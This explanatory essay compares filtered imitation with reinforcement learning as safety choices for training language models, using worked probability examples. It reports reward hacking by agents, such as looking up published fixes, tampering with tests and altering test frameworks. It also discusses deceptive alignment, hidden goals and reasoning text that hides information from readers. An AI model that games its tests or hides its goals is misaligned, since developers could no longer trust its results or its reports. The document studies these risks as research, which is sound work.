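# Is imitating filtered samples safer than reinforcement learning?

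## How filtered imitation and reinforcement learning train a model

Filtered imitation and reinforcement learning both improve a language model after its basic training. In both, the model writes many answers to a set of tasks, and a program or a judge scores each one. In filtered imitation, often called rejection-sampling fine-tuning in the technical literature, developers keep the answers that score well and train the model to reproduce them. Reinforcement learning (RL) also uses the answers that score badly, making each sampled answer more or less probable according to its score. Some alignment researchers, who work on getting AI systems to do what their designers intend, think filtered imitation is safer because a filter can only select among answers the model might have written anyway.

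### The pretrained model and imitation

In pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. It gives every possible next token a probability. Multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text, so a pretrained model is a probability distribution over texts. A computer samples from it by drawing one token, appending it, and drawing again. Such a model does not yet answer questions. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a handbook on training language models with RL, gives the example of a prompt asking for the capital of Italy, which the model may well continue with more quiz questions because quiz questions often come in runs in its training data.

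Researchers also call the pretrained model the prior, a term from Bayesian statistics for what one believes before seeing the evidence. They use both terms loosely for whatever model a given round of training starts from, even a fine-tuned one.

Imitation, or supervised fine-tuning, raises the probability of chosen texts. Developers collect prompts x with good responses y and adjust the network to lower the average loss, −ln π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y after x. If the model gives a demonstrated response a probability of 1 in 100, the loss is 4.6, and at 1 in 10 it is 2.3. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares this objective with that of RL. Because probabilities sum to one, raising the probability of the demonstrated response lowers the combined probability of all others, but the data contain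 only texts to copy and never mark any response as bad.

### Reward, proxy reward and reward hacking

A reward is a number that scores an output. For programming tasks, it usually comes from unit tests, which run the submitted code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. The designers want a correct program, but the tests check its behavior on only a few inputs, so the score used for filtering or training is a proxy reward. Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy without doing what the designers intended.

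Reward hacking happens in ordinary training runs. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a developer report on a reasoning model, describes three main kinds on software tasks built from public code repositories. Agents searched the internet for the published fix, found it in the repository's version history, or tampered with the tests. The developers restricted network access, deleted all version history after the task's starting point, and restored the test files before grading. Agents could still cheat, because a program can alter the testing framework or change the rule for when two values count as equal.

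### One task under both methods

Suppose a model is asked to write a function that returns the median of a list. The prompt shows two tests: the list 3, 1, 2 should give 2, and the list 4, 1, 3, 2 should give 2.5. The model samples eight answers. Five return the middle element without sorting the list and fail, and one crashes. The other two pass. One sorts the list and handles odd and even lengths correctly. The other is a reward hack that looks up the expected results in a table of the two test lists.

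Under filtered imitation, the developers discard the six failures, so the model never trains on them. The acceptance rate, the fraction of sampled outputs that the filter keeps, is 2/8, or 25%. The developers repeat this for many other prompts, pool the answers that passed, and run supervised fine-tuning on them, using the model's own answers in place of human demonstrations. This makes the model more likely to write the sorting function, but also more likely to write the lookup table, because the tests gave both answers the same score and the fine-tuning treats them alike. One cycle of sampling, filtering and imitating is called a round. Developers can stop after one round or start another from the fine-tuned model.

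When the score is a number rather than a pass or fail, someone has to choose which answers to keep. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes two common rules. The first keeps the best answer to each prompt, and the second keeps the highest-scoring answers across all prompts. The choice matters because the second rule can drop a prompt from the training data entirely if all its answers score low.

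A pass-or-fail filter similarly favors problems the model can already solve. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model on counting problems with a single whole-number answer. He sampled 192 answers to each of 100 problems of mixed difficulty, 19,200 in all, and kept 7,961 after removing wrong answers and exact duplicates. Hard problems made up 34 of the 100 but supplied only 595 of the kept answers, and five problems had no correct answers.

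The same eight median functions can also be used for a policy-gradient update, an RL step that raises the probability of sampled outputs in proportion to their reward. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used version, compares each answer with the others in its group. Each passing answer earns 1 and each failing answer 0, so the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing answer a weight, called its advantage, of about +1.73, and each failing answer about −0.58. The update then moves the network in the direction that raises ln π(y | x) for answers with positive weights and lowers it for the rest. The sorting function and the lookup table again get equal positive weights, but this time the update also pushes down the unsorted and crashing versions. Filtered imitation amounts to using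 weights of one and zero, so the two updates are more similar than their names suggest. If all eight answers had passed, or all eight had failed, every advantage would be zero and the group would contribute nothing to the update.

After the step, the updated model writes new answers and the cycle repeats. These answers are called on-policy data because they come from the current version of the model. Chaudhry's GRPO runs repeated the cycle 300 times with 64 answers per step, for a total of 19,200. Filtered imitation drew the same number all at once from the starting model. To save computing time, large developers also train on answers from slightly older versions. Microsoft AI made five updates before refreshing the copy of the model that writes the answers, and threw away answers from copies more than eight refreshes old.

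### Selecting answers without training

Best-of-n sampling is easy to confuse with filtered imitation because it also draws several outputs and selects among them. The system draws n outputs, scores them, and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. As Lambert points out, this leaves the underlying model unchanged, so the system must draw n outputs for every question. Filtered imitation draws them during training and fine-tunes the model on the selected ones, so that afterwards it needs only one output per question. The fine-tuned model can also apply what it learned to prompts where no filter has been run. *RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) describes its method as a model learning repeatedly from its own best-of-n behaviour.

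### Distance from the starting model

How far has training moved a model? The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(new ‖ old) = Σ p_new(y) · ln( p_new(y) / p_old(y) )

The sum runs over all outputs y, and natural logarithms give the result in nats. The median task can be simplified to two outcomes, pass and fail. The old model passes 25% of the time. If the new model passes 90% of the time, the divergence is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.25) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.75) ≈ 1.15 − 0.20 = 0.95 nats. If it passed only half the time, the divergence would be 0.14 nats. An unchanged model would have a divergence of zero.

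The order of the two models matters. In this order, the divergence is large when the new model often produces outputs that the old one hardly ever produced, and infinite if the new model produces something to which the old one gave no probability. Dong and colleagues chose this form for that reason. The divergence doesn't measure whether the outputs are good, so a move towards the lookup table can have the same divergence as a move towards the sorting function.

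KL-regularised RL maximises the expected reward minus a penalty, which is β times the KL divergence from the starting model. A larger β penalises moving away more strongly. Filtered imitation can do something similar by subtracting the penalty from each answer's score before ranking the answers. The penalty is optional in current RL. Chaudhry set it to zero, and Microsoft AI's published training objective has no such term. That objective instead clips the size of individual updates, which limits each step but not how far the model moves in total.

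### Goal-directedness as behaviour

The safety debate is largely about goal-directedness, the tendency to adapt one's means, including novel ones, to bring about a particular outcome. Researchers can test for it without a theory of what happens inside the network by blocking the method a system has been using and observing what it does next. Suppose a model has been writing lookup tables to pass tests, and the tests are then hidden from it. If it keeps writing tables for whatever examples the prompt contains, and fails, it has a habit, whereas if it starts searching the disk for the test file, it is adapting its means to pass.

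Real agents have shown the second sort of behaviour. Xiaomi's LLM-Core team reports in *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) that agents asked to repair old versions of software found the published repair by several routes. One installed a newer release of the package and read its source code, another downloaded the project's latest version, and a third went through the change history attached to the bug report. Each case comes from a single attempt on a different project, so they show the range of routes agents found more than they show one agent switching routes. The "hack agent" that the team ran on its training environments before the main run is a better example. When the developers closed the leaks it had found, it found others, and it took several rounds before it found none. That agent was instructed to look for exploits, but the worry about RL is that training on a proxy reward could produce the same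 persistence without such instructions.

### Where developers use each method

Filtered imitation was for a time a rival to RL. In 2023, Dong and colleagues proposed sampling K answers per prompt from the current model, fine-tuning on the one with the highest reward (an acceptance rate of 1/K), and repeating until the reward stopped rising. They objected to the standard policy-gradient method of the time partly because it was unstable and typically held four models in memory at once, while their method could load one at a time. Lambert lists Meta's Llama 2 Chat models, also from 2023, among the well-known systems trained with rejection sampling.

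By 2026 developers mostly use filtered imitation and reinforcement learning (RL) together. Microsoft AI used RL to train three specialist models, one for science and mathematics, one for software work with tools, and one for helpfulness and safety. During training it repeatedly collected answers from the RL runs, kept the successful ones, fine-tuned an earlier checkpoint on them and resumed RL from there. This rescued runs that had broken down, carried progress over to newer base models, and let the developers discard samples that showed reward hacking. Fine-tuning on about a million reasoning traces was enough to match the RL-trained teacher that produced them. A mixture that included traces ending in wrong answers worked about as well as successful traces alone, which suggests that filtering for correctness added little at this stage to what the model gained by copying the teacher. Microsoft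 AI then merged the three specialists into one model with a final round of fine-tuning on filtered answers, followed by a short RL stage.

Other developers combine imitation and RL differently. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) trains a model for robots and other physical tasks with RL, fine-tunes a fresh copy of the pretrained checkpoint on filtered answers from the RL-trained model, and then applies more RL. After RL, *K2-Horizon* (2026) fine-tunes three of its models on work produced mainly by other companies' models, and keeps only the correct attempts for the last phase. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) trains specialists by fine-tuning and then GRPO, and merges them by on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from teacher models' judgements of its own samples. Its developers dropped the mixed RL stage they had used before.

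In most of these pipelines, the samples being filtered come from a model that has already been trained with RL. The safety argument concerns samples from a pretrained model that has had no RL. Even in that case, filtered imitation and RL generally don't produce equally capable models. On Chaudhry's mixed problems, the starting model scored 67.3%, one round of filtered imitation raised this to 69.6%, and GRPO with the same number of samples reached 78.8%. A model that has learned less may look safer only because it is worse at everything, including finding hacks. The question is therefore whether filtered imitation produces a safer model than RL when both reach the same performance on the intended task.

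## The argument that filtered imitation is safer

Sam Marks (2022) made the fullest case for imitation in *Safety considerations for online generative modeling*. He wrote mostly about game-playing agents, comparing agents that copy high-scoring play with agents trained by reinforcement learning to score highly, but much of his reasoning also applies to language models. He described his arguments as somewhere between suggestive sketches and attempts to justify an intuition, and he wanted experiments to test them.

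### The cat picture

One way to generate a picture of a cat is to take an image classifier, a network that scores how cat-like a picture is, and adjust the pixels until the score is as high as possible. The result is a jumble of whiskers, ears and fur that looks nothing like a cat. Another way is to use a generative model, which has learned to produce pictures resembling its training data. Given the caption "cat", it generates a picture of an ordinary cat.

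The classifier's score acts as a proxy reward. Marks argues that an agent that optimised the world for such a score would produce a world as strange as the first picture. People would rather have a normal-looking world that also scores well, and a generative model seems suited to producing one because it starts from what is normal.

### Decision transformers

A decision transformer applies the same idea to actions. It uses the type of neural network behind most language models but trains on records of games instead of text. For each moment in the Atari game Breakout, a record lists the points the player went on to collect, what was on the screen, and what the player did. The network learns to predict each action from everything before it in the record.

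To make the network play, developers begin a new record with the score they want, say 100. The network outputs an action, the game returns a new screen and perhaps 7 points, the target drops to 93, and the network outputs the next action. A high target makes the network play like a person on the way to a high score, whereas without a target it would play like a typical person in its data.

Such an agent can't do much better than the best players in its training data. Marks considers two ways past that limit. Policy-gradient training on the game score would work, but he thinks it would probably ruin the safety advantages. The online decision transformer plays games itself, adds the records to its training data, and keeps learning to predict them. This is close to several rounds of filtered imitation, except that filtered imitation discards the bad games before training, while the decision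 transformer learns from all of them and is conditioned on a high score when it plays. Both methods are meant to reproduce the parts of the model's existing behaviour that scored well.

### Three ways to ask for a high reward

Marks lists three ways to condition on reward. They behave very differently on a hypothetical set of recorded games in which 90% score 0, 9.99% score 2, and one in 10,000 scores 12 by exploiting a bug.

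Developers can ask for a fixed reward. A target of 2 gives only the honest good games, and the bug never appears. They can also set the target by percentile, using the rewards seen so far. Asking for the top 10% allows the bug, but only in one game out of 1,000. A percentile target makes the agent a quantilizer, a system that picks at random from the top fraction of a trusted distribution. Marks favoured this version.

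The third way multiplies the probability of each game by the exponential of its reward. The zero-scoring games then have a total weight of 0.90, the good games 0.74, and the buggy ones 16.3, so the agent exploits the bug in 91% of its games. Marks was more nervous about this version because a high enough reward can make almost any improbable game likely.

Exponential weighting, one of Marks's three kinds of conditioning, has the same ideal result as KL-regularised RL. In an appendix, he shows that the policy with probabilities proportional to p_old(y) · exp(r(y)), where r(y) is the reward, is the optimum for KL-regularised RL with the penalty weight β set to 1. He says that many of his safety considerations apply to both conditioning and RL. His main worry seems to be how strongly a method favours extreme rewards, which only partly depends on whether the method is imitation or RL.

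### What imitation is supposed to prevent

According to Marks, an agent that imitates people has three main advantages. First, it avoids unsafe exploration, which is the harm an agent does while still learning what its actions lead to. An imitator learns from records, so it is fairly competent by the time it acts. Second, human records contain values that the reward leaves out. If the people in the data never knock over vases, the imitator is unlikely to do so even when the reward would favour it. Third, it tries fewer new things, so it misses some good strategies but is also less likely to hack its reward, deceive people or resist being switched off.

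A model that imitates its own filtered samples keeps only part of this safety advantage. It has to attempt the tasks before anyone can filter the results, so an agent with access to real systems can do damage during sampling. The vase argument also weakens, because the records now show what the model did rather than what people did. Marks pointed out this problem in the online version, where an agent left running long enough could come to treat broken vases and reward hacking as both normal and high-scoring. He suggested giving human feedback on the first bad attempts, or always drawing a fixed share of the training data, perhaps half, from the original human records.

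He also worried that unfamiliar inputs might produce unfamiliar behaviour. A network might imitate people by planning three steps ahead in a human-like model of the world, and a small change to four steps could shift its behaviour unexpectedly. Bad behaviour might also lie very close to good behaviour, in which case staying near the starting point would give little protection. The lookup table in the median task is an example, since it is short, ordinary code.

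Commenters argued with Marks about how fast a newly discovered hack would spread. One objected that a capable network learns how its environment works, so a single game with an enormous score could change its strategy at once. Marks replied that if the agent stores its last 10,000 games and aims for the top 5%, 500 games meet the target, and only one of them is the hack. A network that always hacked when asked for a top-5% score would predict the other 499 badly, so training should raise the hack's probability only a little. The critic answered that the network doesn't use the stored games when it acts, and that one score of 10,000 among scores near 100 would distort its estimate of what a high score is. But in the algorithm Marks had in mind, the target is set from the stored games, and the network learns to resemble past games with that reward rather than to get the reward by any means.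 His reply looks sound for a single update, though repeating the cycle can give the hack a larger share each time.

Marks proposed settling the matter by experiment. In one simple test environment, an agent waters tomatoes and can cheat by putting a bucket on its head. He wanted to know whether an online imitator would start using the bucket suddenly and for whole episodes, or hesitantly, which would give people time to step in.

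### The case against capability-seeking reinforcement learning

While Marks concentrated on the merits of imitation, *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety* (2024), an online essay prompted by OpenAI's o1 and o3 reasoning models, concentrates on the dangers of RL. The essay argues that a model trained only to predict human text has little pressure to exceed human ability. Such a model isn't trained to plan ahead, so it has no reason to lie strategically, and it works through hard problems in written steps, its chain of thought, that people can read.

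On this account, planning becomes useful once training rewards correct final answers. Human ability stops being a natural reference point, because the model is now trained to solve problems rather than to sound like a person. The written steps also become less trustworthy, since any text that leads to the right answer earns the reward, including text that looks like ordinary reasoning but carries extra information in a form readers miss.

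The essay objects to "open-ended RL", which is meant to make models more capable. It accepts reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which human ratings supply the reward, on the grounds that RLHF mostly teaches a model to use abilities it already has. But this distinction doesn't match the one between RL and filtered imitation. A filter that keeps every solution with the right final answer also doesn't check how the solution reached it, and developers who run it round after round are usually trying to make the model more capable. By the essay's own standard, this kind of filtered imitation deserves some of the same suspicion.

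One commenter there disagreed about what to hold fixed in the comparison. The commenter would expect RL to add risk if the underlying text generator were the same, and rated Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking as riskier than the ordinary Gemini 2.0 Flash. But if two models had equal test results, the commenter would worry more about one that reached them with no visible reasoning than about one that used RL and a written chain of thought. The author replied that it was wrong to compare models at equal capability, because the first priority should be to stay below a dangerous level. That answer is reasonable for someone deciding how far AI should go, but it doesn't help a developer who has already chosen a level of performance and needs a method for reaching it.

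### The argument in five premises

Marks and the critics of RL don't set out their reasoning as a formal argument, but it can take the following form:

1. The pretrained model's ordinary behaviour is acceptably safe.
2. Filtering only conditions that behaviour, by selecting among outputs the model could already produce.
3. Conditioning moves the model a bounded distance from where it started.
4. A model close to the prior is less goal-directed than one far from it.
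5. Reinforcement learning lacks these limits.

If all five hold, filtered imitation should give a safer model than RL at the same performance.

The starting point is safer in some settings than in others. Marks restricted his proposal to tasks where people can demonstrate a safe baseline, even an incompetent one. He thought tending a kitchen or running a company would probably qualify, but was less sure about managing a power grid. A language model's prior comes from internet text, which is a much less careful demonstration. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* treats the usual pretraining objective as clearly flawed because a model that imitates its data also imitates the misinformation and offensive language in it. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), which examines how to use predictive models safely by choosing what to condition them on, raises a stranger problem.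 A model that predicts the world may end up predicting the output of other AI systems, possibly without its users knowing, and those systems might be dangerous.

Premises 2 and 3 are the mathematical part. In the made-up game, a filter that keeps the top tenth of the samples can't make any game more than ten times as likely. This bound holds for exact conditioning, which fine-tuning a network only approximates.

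The argument relies on premise 4 to get from a claim about probabilities to a claim about goals. *Conditioning Generative Models for Alignment* offers one reason to believe this premise. Agents act on preferences, whereas a generative model only represents how likely different worlds are, and conditioning picks out the likely worlds that meet some requirement. But people wrote most of the text such a model learned from, and people have goals, so a model can stay very close to that text and still convincingly imitate someone pursuing a goal.

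The appendix to Marks's essay shows that premise 5 is too broad, because KL-regularised RL has a limit, set by the penalty. The premise is more plausible for RL without a penalty, which is how Chaudhry and Microsoft AI trained their models. Even there, we can't tell from the lack of a stated limit how far a particular run will move.

### The exchange under Christiano's essay

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, considered the claim that RLHF is less safe than imitation or conditioning. He thought it was probably false for equally useful models, though he was uncertain. He suspected that the differences were small and that only experiments could settle the question, and he complained that he had mostly not seen the arguments laid out carefully.

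A commenter called Jozdien argued that a pretrained model is useful partly because its outputs reflect a prior based on our world, and things likely in our world tend to be fairly safe. Jozdien worried that RLHF changes this prior, and that a change meant only to make conversations less toxic might affect the rest of the model in unpredictable ways. Christiano answered that nearly all the differences Jozdien had in mind come from supervised fine-tuning, and Jozdien agreed that the worry applied there too. Filtered imitation is a kind of supervised fine-tuning, so the worry would also apply to it.

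In the exchange, Jozdien had cited work on mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's answers, as a sign of what RLHF does. The model was OpenAI's text-davinci-002. According to a comment under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, OpenAI seems to have made it by fine-tuning on the model outputs that human reviewers rated highest, which is filtered imitation. Another reply pointed out that RLHF models lose variety too, so the example doesn't favour either method.

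When another reader asked about imitation in general, Christiano said a simple reason to think it safer is that an imitator won't deliberately do things its demonstrator wouldn't do, whereas a model trained with RLHF may find creative and harmful ways to get reward. But he doubted that others had this reason in mind, and he thought it wouldn't support their broader arguments. He thought they were mainly worried about deceptive alignment, in which a model with its own goals behaves well during training so that it can pursue those goals later. He didn't know of a precise argument that RLHF makes deceptive alignment more likely.

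One commenter tried to supply such an argument by comparing two models with identical outputs. Developers train the first by RL, with a reward from probes that read the network's internal activity and estimate whether it is being truthful. They train the second only to copy the first model's answers. The commenter expected the first to score as more truthful on the probes, because only the first model's training had shaped its internal activity to satisfy them. More generally, the commenter argued, training a model purely to predict penalizes any bias in its predictions, including bias that serves a goal, and asking the model for a high reward does not change that training objective.

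This way of thinking struck Christiano as closer to anthropomorphism or magical thinking than to an argument. Developers know that training optimises one model for prediction loss and the other for reward, but they don't know what goal, if any, either model has. The probe example shows that two models can behave alike and differ inside, but not that the RL-trained one is more likely to have a hidden goal. The reward in that example also acts directly on the network's internals, which an ordinary reward for correct answers does not.

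In the same discussion, Marks, who made the fullest case for imitation, was sceptical about part of the argument for it. He considered a procedure in which people rate a model's outputs, the model trains on the rated outputs, and users then ask for the kind rated "good". He saw no reason to expect a less agentic persona from this than from policy-gradient training. The best samples from a pretrained model are probably those where it happened to imitate someone useful, and useful people tend to be good at pursuing goals, so selecting those samples would also select for skill at pursuing goals.

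### Two different safety claims

Christiano's distinction separates two claims that discussions of imitation often treat as one. The first is that filtered imitation leads to fewer harmful novel actions, and the second is that it makes hidden misaligned goals less likely. The claims need different premises, and someone could accept the first but reject the second.

The claim about novel actions concerns the model's outputs. It depends on the prior rarely producing harmful actions, the filter only conditioning the prior, and a bound on how much conditioning can change the prior. It favours filtered imitation over RL only if RL lacks a comparable bound. It doesn't depend on premise 4, because an action can be improbable whether or not the model has goals.

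This claim is strongest for elaborate schemes that a pretrained model would almost never produce by chance. Filtered imitation gives little protection against familiar hacks. In the median task, the filter raised the share of answers that used the lookup table from one in eight to one in two. Christiano's simple reason for trusting imitation also depends on the demonstrator, which in filtered imitation is an earlier version of the model. It therefore supports only the conclusion that the new model won't deliberately do what the old one wouldn't have done.

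The claim about hidden goals concerns the network's internals, and it needs stronger versions of several premises. The pretrained model must be free of hidden goals as well as behave acceptably in ordinary use. Closeness to the prior must make such goals less likely to form, and RL must make them more likely. A bound on the change in outputs can't establish any of this, because a deceptively aligned model could give the same answers during training as an honest one, and the KL divergence between the two on the training tasks could then be zero. The commenter with the two-model example appeals to the training objective instead of closeness, but then has to show that a prediction objective keeps hidden goals from forming.

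Marks conceded that generative modelling leaves many of these problems open, including the possibility that a trained network contains a search process with a goal of its own. Cohen and Hutter are more confident. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, they argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction, and they answer six counterarguments. Most of these involve a subroutine inside the imitator, where a hidden goal would have to be.

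The two claims also require different evidence. Counting reward hacks tests the first but provides little evidence about the second. Some people have cited RLHF-trained models that express a wish not to be shut down as evidence that RLHF encourages deceptive alignment. Christiano thought this was an unreasonable interpretation of the results, and another commenter noted that large enough pretrained models behaved in much the same way without any RLHF.

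## What one round of filtering does to the distribution

Premises 2 and 3 are that filtering only conditions the pretrained model's behaviour and that conditioning moves it a bounded distance. Both are claims about probabilities, so for a single round we can check them with Bayes' rule, assuming at first that fine-tuning reproduces the accepted samples perfectly. Similar algebra shows that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty also conditions the model, which counts against premise 5.

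### What the filter keeps

Take one prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the model writes the output y, and let f(y) be the probability that y passes the filter. With reliable unit tests f(y) is always 0 or 1, but with a human judge or a test that sometimes misfires it can be anything in between. The acceptance rate is then

a = Σ p(y) · f(y)

The chance that the model writes y and the filter then accepts it is p(y) · f(y). Dividing by the chance that the filter accepts anything at all gives the distribution of the accepted samples:

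q(y) = p(y) · f(y) / a

This is Bayes' rule. The prior is p, the evidence is that the sample passed, and the posterior, or updated distribution, is q. An output with probability zero under p still has probability zero under q, so the filter selects among things the model could already write, as premise 2 requires. This alone rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so it matters how much the filter can raise an output's probability.

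Since f(y) never exceeds 1, q(y) can't exceed p(y)/a. At an acceptance rate of 25%, filtering can make an output at most four times as likely. The same limit applies to any group of outputs, such as all the reward hacks together. The lookup table in the median task became exactly four times as likely, the maximum.

The KL divergence has a limit too. Substituting f(y)/a for q(y)/p(y) in its formula gives

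KL(q ‖ p) = ln(1/a) + Σ q(y) · ln f(y)

The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so the divergence is at most ln(1/a). It equals ln(1/a) when the filter either always accepts or always rejects any given sample. For an acceptance rate of 25%, the bound is 1.39 nats.

These bounds allow large changes when passes are rare. Suppose a model solves a hard problem honestly once in 10,000 tries, hacks it equally often, and otherwise fails. The acceptance rate is 2 in 10,000, so the bound lets an output become up to 5,000 times as likely, and half of the accepted answers are hacks. An acceptance rate averaged over a dataset can hide such problems, so the bound has to be calculated separately for each prompt.

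### An example with three kinds of answer

Suppose 0.1% of a model's answers are hacks, which always pass. Another 20% are honest solutions, which pass 90% of the time because the tests are slightly unreliable. The remaining 79.9% are failures, and 5% of them slip through. For 100,000 samples, the filter has this effect:

| Kind of answer | Samples | Accepted | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
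| Hack | 100 | 100 | 0.1% | 0.45% |
| Honest solution | 20,000 | 18,000 | 20% | 81.5% |
| Failure | 79,900 | 3,995 | 79.9% | 18.1% |

The filter accepts 22,095 answers, so a is about 0.221 and no answer can become more than 4.53 times as likely. Hacks reach that limit because they always pass. Honest solutions become 4.07 times as likely, so the ratio of hacks to honest solutions rises only slightly, from one per 200 to one per 180. A model that copied the accepted answers exactly would pass 75% of the time, up from 22%, and nearly all of the improvement would come from honest solutions. This is a favourable case for filtered imitation, because honest solutions are common at the start and the tests rarely reject them.

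The filtered model's KL divergence from the original is 0.88 nats, well below the limit of ln(1/0.221), or 1.51 nats. But a model that hacked 20% of the time, and otherwise kept the original proportions of honest solutions and failures, would have the same divergence, so 0.88 nats doesn't by itself mean that hacks are rare. KL divergence averages over all the new model's outputs, so it can stay small even when one rare kind of output becomes 200 times as common. The limit on each output's probability rules out such an increase.

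In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic checker supplies the reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) points out that a KL limit controls how often the model hacks only relative to how often the starting model did. Hacks are sure to be rare only if both the limit and the starting rate are small. Premise 3 is true of one round of exact filtering, but "a bounded distance" is too vague for a safety argument. Filtering gives a bound on every output, which is much more useful than a bound on the average.

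### The closest model that always passes

If a filter's verdicts are deterministic, filtering also changes the model's distribution as little as possible while ensuring that every sample passes. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) prove in *RL's Razor* that, among all distributions whose samples always pass, the filtered one has the smallest KL divergence from the original.

The proof is short. Call the filtered distribution q, and let m be any model that always passes. All of m's outputs are ones the filter accepts, and for those outputs p(y) = a · q(y). Putting this into the KL formula gives

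KL(m ‖ p) = KL(m ‖ q) + ln(1/a)

The last term is the same for every model that always passes. The term before it is zero if m equals q and positive otherwise, so q is the unique closest choice.

Being closest to the original model doesn't make the filtered model the safest choice. Suppose that in the median task the original model's eight answers are all different and equally likely. The filtered model writes the sorting function half the time and the lookup table half the time, which puts it 1.39 nats from the original. A model that always wrote the sorting function would be 2.08 nats away, as would one that always wrote the lookup table. The designers want the sorting function every time, so they have to move further from the original model than filtering does.

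### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

In symbols, KL-regularised RL looks for the model m that maximises

J(m) = E_m[r(y)] − β · KL(m ‖ p)

Here E_m means the average over m's outputs. To find the best m, first define a reweighted version of the original model, which multiplies the probability of each output by an exponential of its reward:

p_β(y) = p(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

The constant Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Writing out the divergence of m from this distribution gives

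KL(m ‖ p_β) = KL(m ‖ p) − E_m[r(y)]/β + ln Z

and rearranging gives

J(m) = β · ln Z − β · KL(m ‖ p_β)

The first term doesn't depend on m, so J is largest when the divergence is zero, which happens only when m equals p_β. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof, which extends Marks's result for β = 1 to any penalty.

For any filter, there is a reward for which KL-regularised RL has the same ideal result as one round of filtering. That reward is ln f(y), with β set to 1. The exponential of the reward is then f(y), Z is the acceptance rate a, and the best model is p(y) · f(y)/a.

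The more usual reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If each output always gets the same verdict, the ideal RL model multiplies the probability of every passing output by one factor and that of every failing output by a smaller one. As β shrinks towards zero, it approaches the filtered model. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (2025), which proposes the filtered model as the ideal target for training on checkable problems, describes the same limit. For any β above zero, the ideal RL model is closer to the original than the filtered model is, and it multiplies each output's probability by less than 1/a. In the median task, a β of about 0.30 gives a model that passes 90% of the time, writing the sorting function and the lookup table 45% of the time each. This model is 0.95 nats from the original, compared with 1.39 for the filtered model.

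Premise 5 is therefore false, at least in the ideal case, for RL with a KL penalty and a reliable pass-or-fail reward. Like filtering, this kind of RL conditions the prior, and its limit is at least as strict.

Filtering and RL differ more when tests are unreliable. In the example with three kinds of answer, the expected reward is 1 for a hack, 0.9 for an honest solution and 0.05 for a failure. With β at about 0.29, the ideal RL model passes 75% of the time, like the filtered model, but hacks slightly more often, in 0.57% of its answers compared with the filtered model's 0.45%. Hacks rise to 3.6% of the RL model's answers at a β of 0.05 and 99% at 0.01, because even a small advantage in expected reward outweighs a weak enough penalty. Developers can lower β as far as they like, while the strength of a single round of filtering is fixed.

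The problem is worse when rewards have no upper limit. In an online discussion of RLHF, one commenter imagined a million ordinary sentences with rewards spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a reward of 100,000. If only sentences that score above 99 are kept, the adversarial sentence has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being sampled. To keep it that rare with exponential weighting, β would have to be about 22,000. The best ordinary sentence would then be only about 0.5% more likely than the worst, so training would achieve almost nothing. Capping the reward at 100 solves the problem, but the designers have to know they need a cap.

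Dymetman points out that, without a penalty, a pass-or-fail reward gives the maximum score to every model that always passes, whether it keeps all the passing answers in their original proportions or repeats a single one.

Even with a penalty, β is hard to interpret. Dymetman calculates the β at which the ideal model passes 90% of the time. It is 0.23 for a starting model that passes 10% of the time and 0.45 for one that passes half the time. The same β can therefore mean very different amounts of change for different starting models, so he suggests choosing the target pass rate and calculating β from it.

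### Reinforcement learning as Bayesian inference

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue that the exponential formula explains what RLHF does. The original model is the prior, the exponential of the reward acts as the likelihood (how well each output fits the evidence), and p_β is the posterior. Statisticians often can't compute a posterior exactly, so they search a family of distributions they can handle for the member closest to it, a method called variational inference. The rearranged formula for J shows that KL-regularised RL performs the same search over all the distributions the neural network can represent.

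On this view, the penalty is an essential part of the objective. Without it, RL would put all the probability on the highest-scoring output, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. A blog post about the paper gives the example of a model that earned a reward of 1 for any text containing the word "Paris". One mention was enough to earn the full reward, but the trained model mentioned Paris as often as possible and its outputs lost most of their variety.

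Korbak and colleagues also separate the choice of a target distribution from the method for reaching it. The target might be the original model's distribution with all the swearing removed and everything else in its old proportions. Developers can reach it by filtering each answer as the model writes it, or approximate it by training a network. A bad result can then occur because the target was wrong or because the method failed to reach it. In the median task, the target includes the lookup table, so the developers would need better tests, not a different training method.

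The paper goes further and suggests that RL is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. RL without a KL penalty degenerates, while Generative Distributional Control, which is not RL, matches a similar target distribution and gets comparable results. The paper concludes that RLHF succeeds because it matches a target distribution, not because it maximises reward. This persuasively explains why models keep their fluency and variety, but it is less useful for choosing a safe method, because a model can match a badly chosen target very well.

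### Objections to the Bayesian view

Several readers of the blog post disagreed. One argued that a model should often give the single output that looks best, and that choosing at random gains nothing. If developers want ten different answers, they can reward variety directly, and there is no particular reason to get it by staying close to internet text.

A footnote in the paper gives a partial answer for tasks such as translation. A model that keeps a full distribution provides estimates of its uncertainty, which tend to be well calibrated for larger models. The most probable output is also often poor, and methods that compare several sampled answers do better. Another reader's reply was more relevant to safety: if people will never be able to judge reliably whether a model's statements are true, staying close to existing data is some protection against a model that exploits their mistakes.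 Someone else in the thread added that a reward model's task is easier if it only has to score text that resembles human writing.

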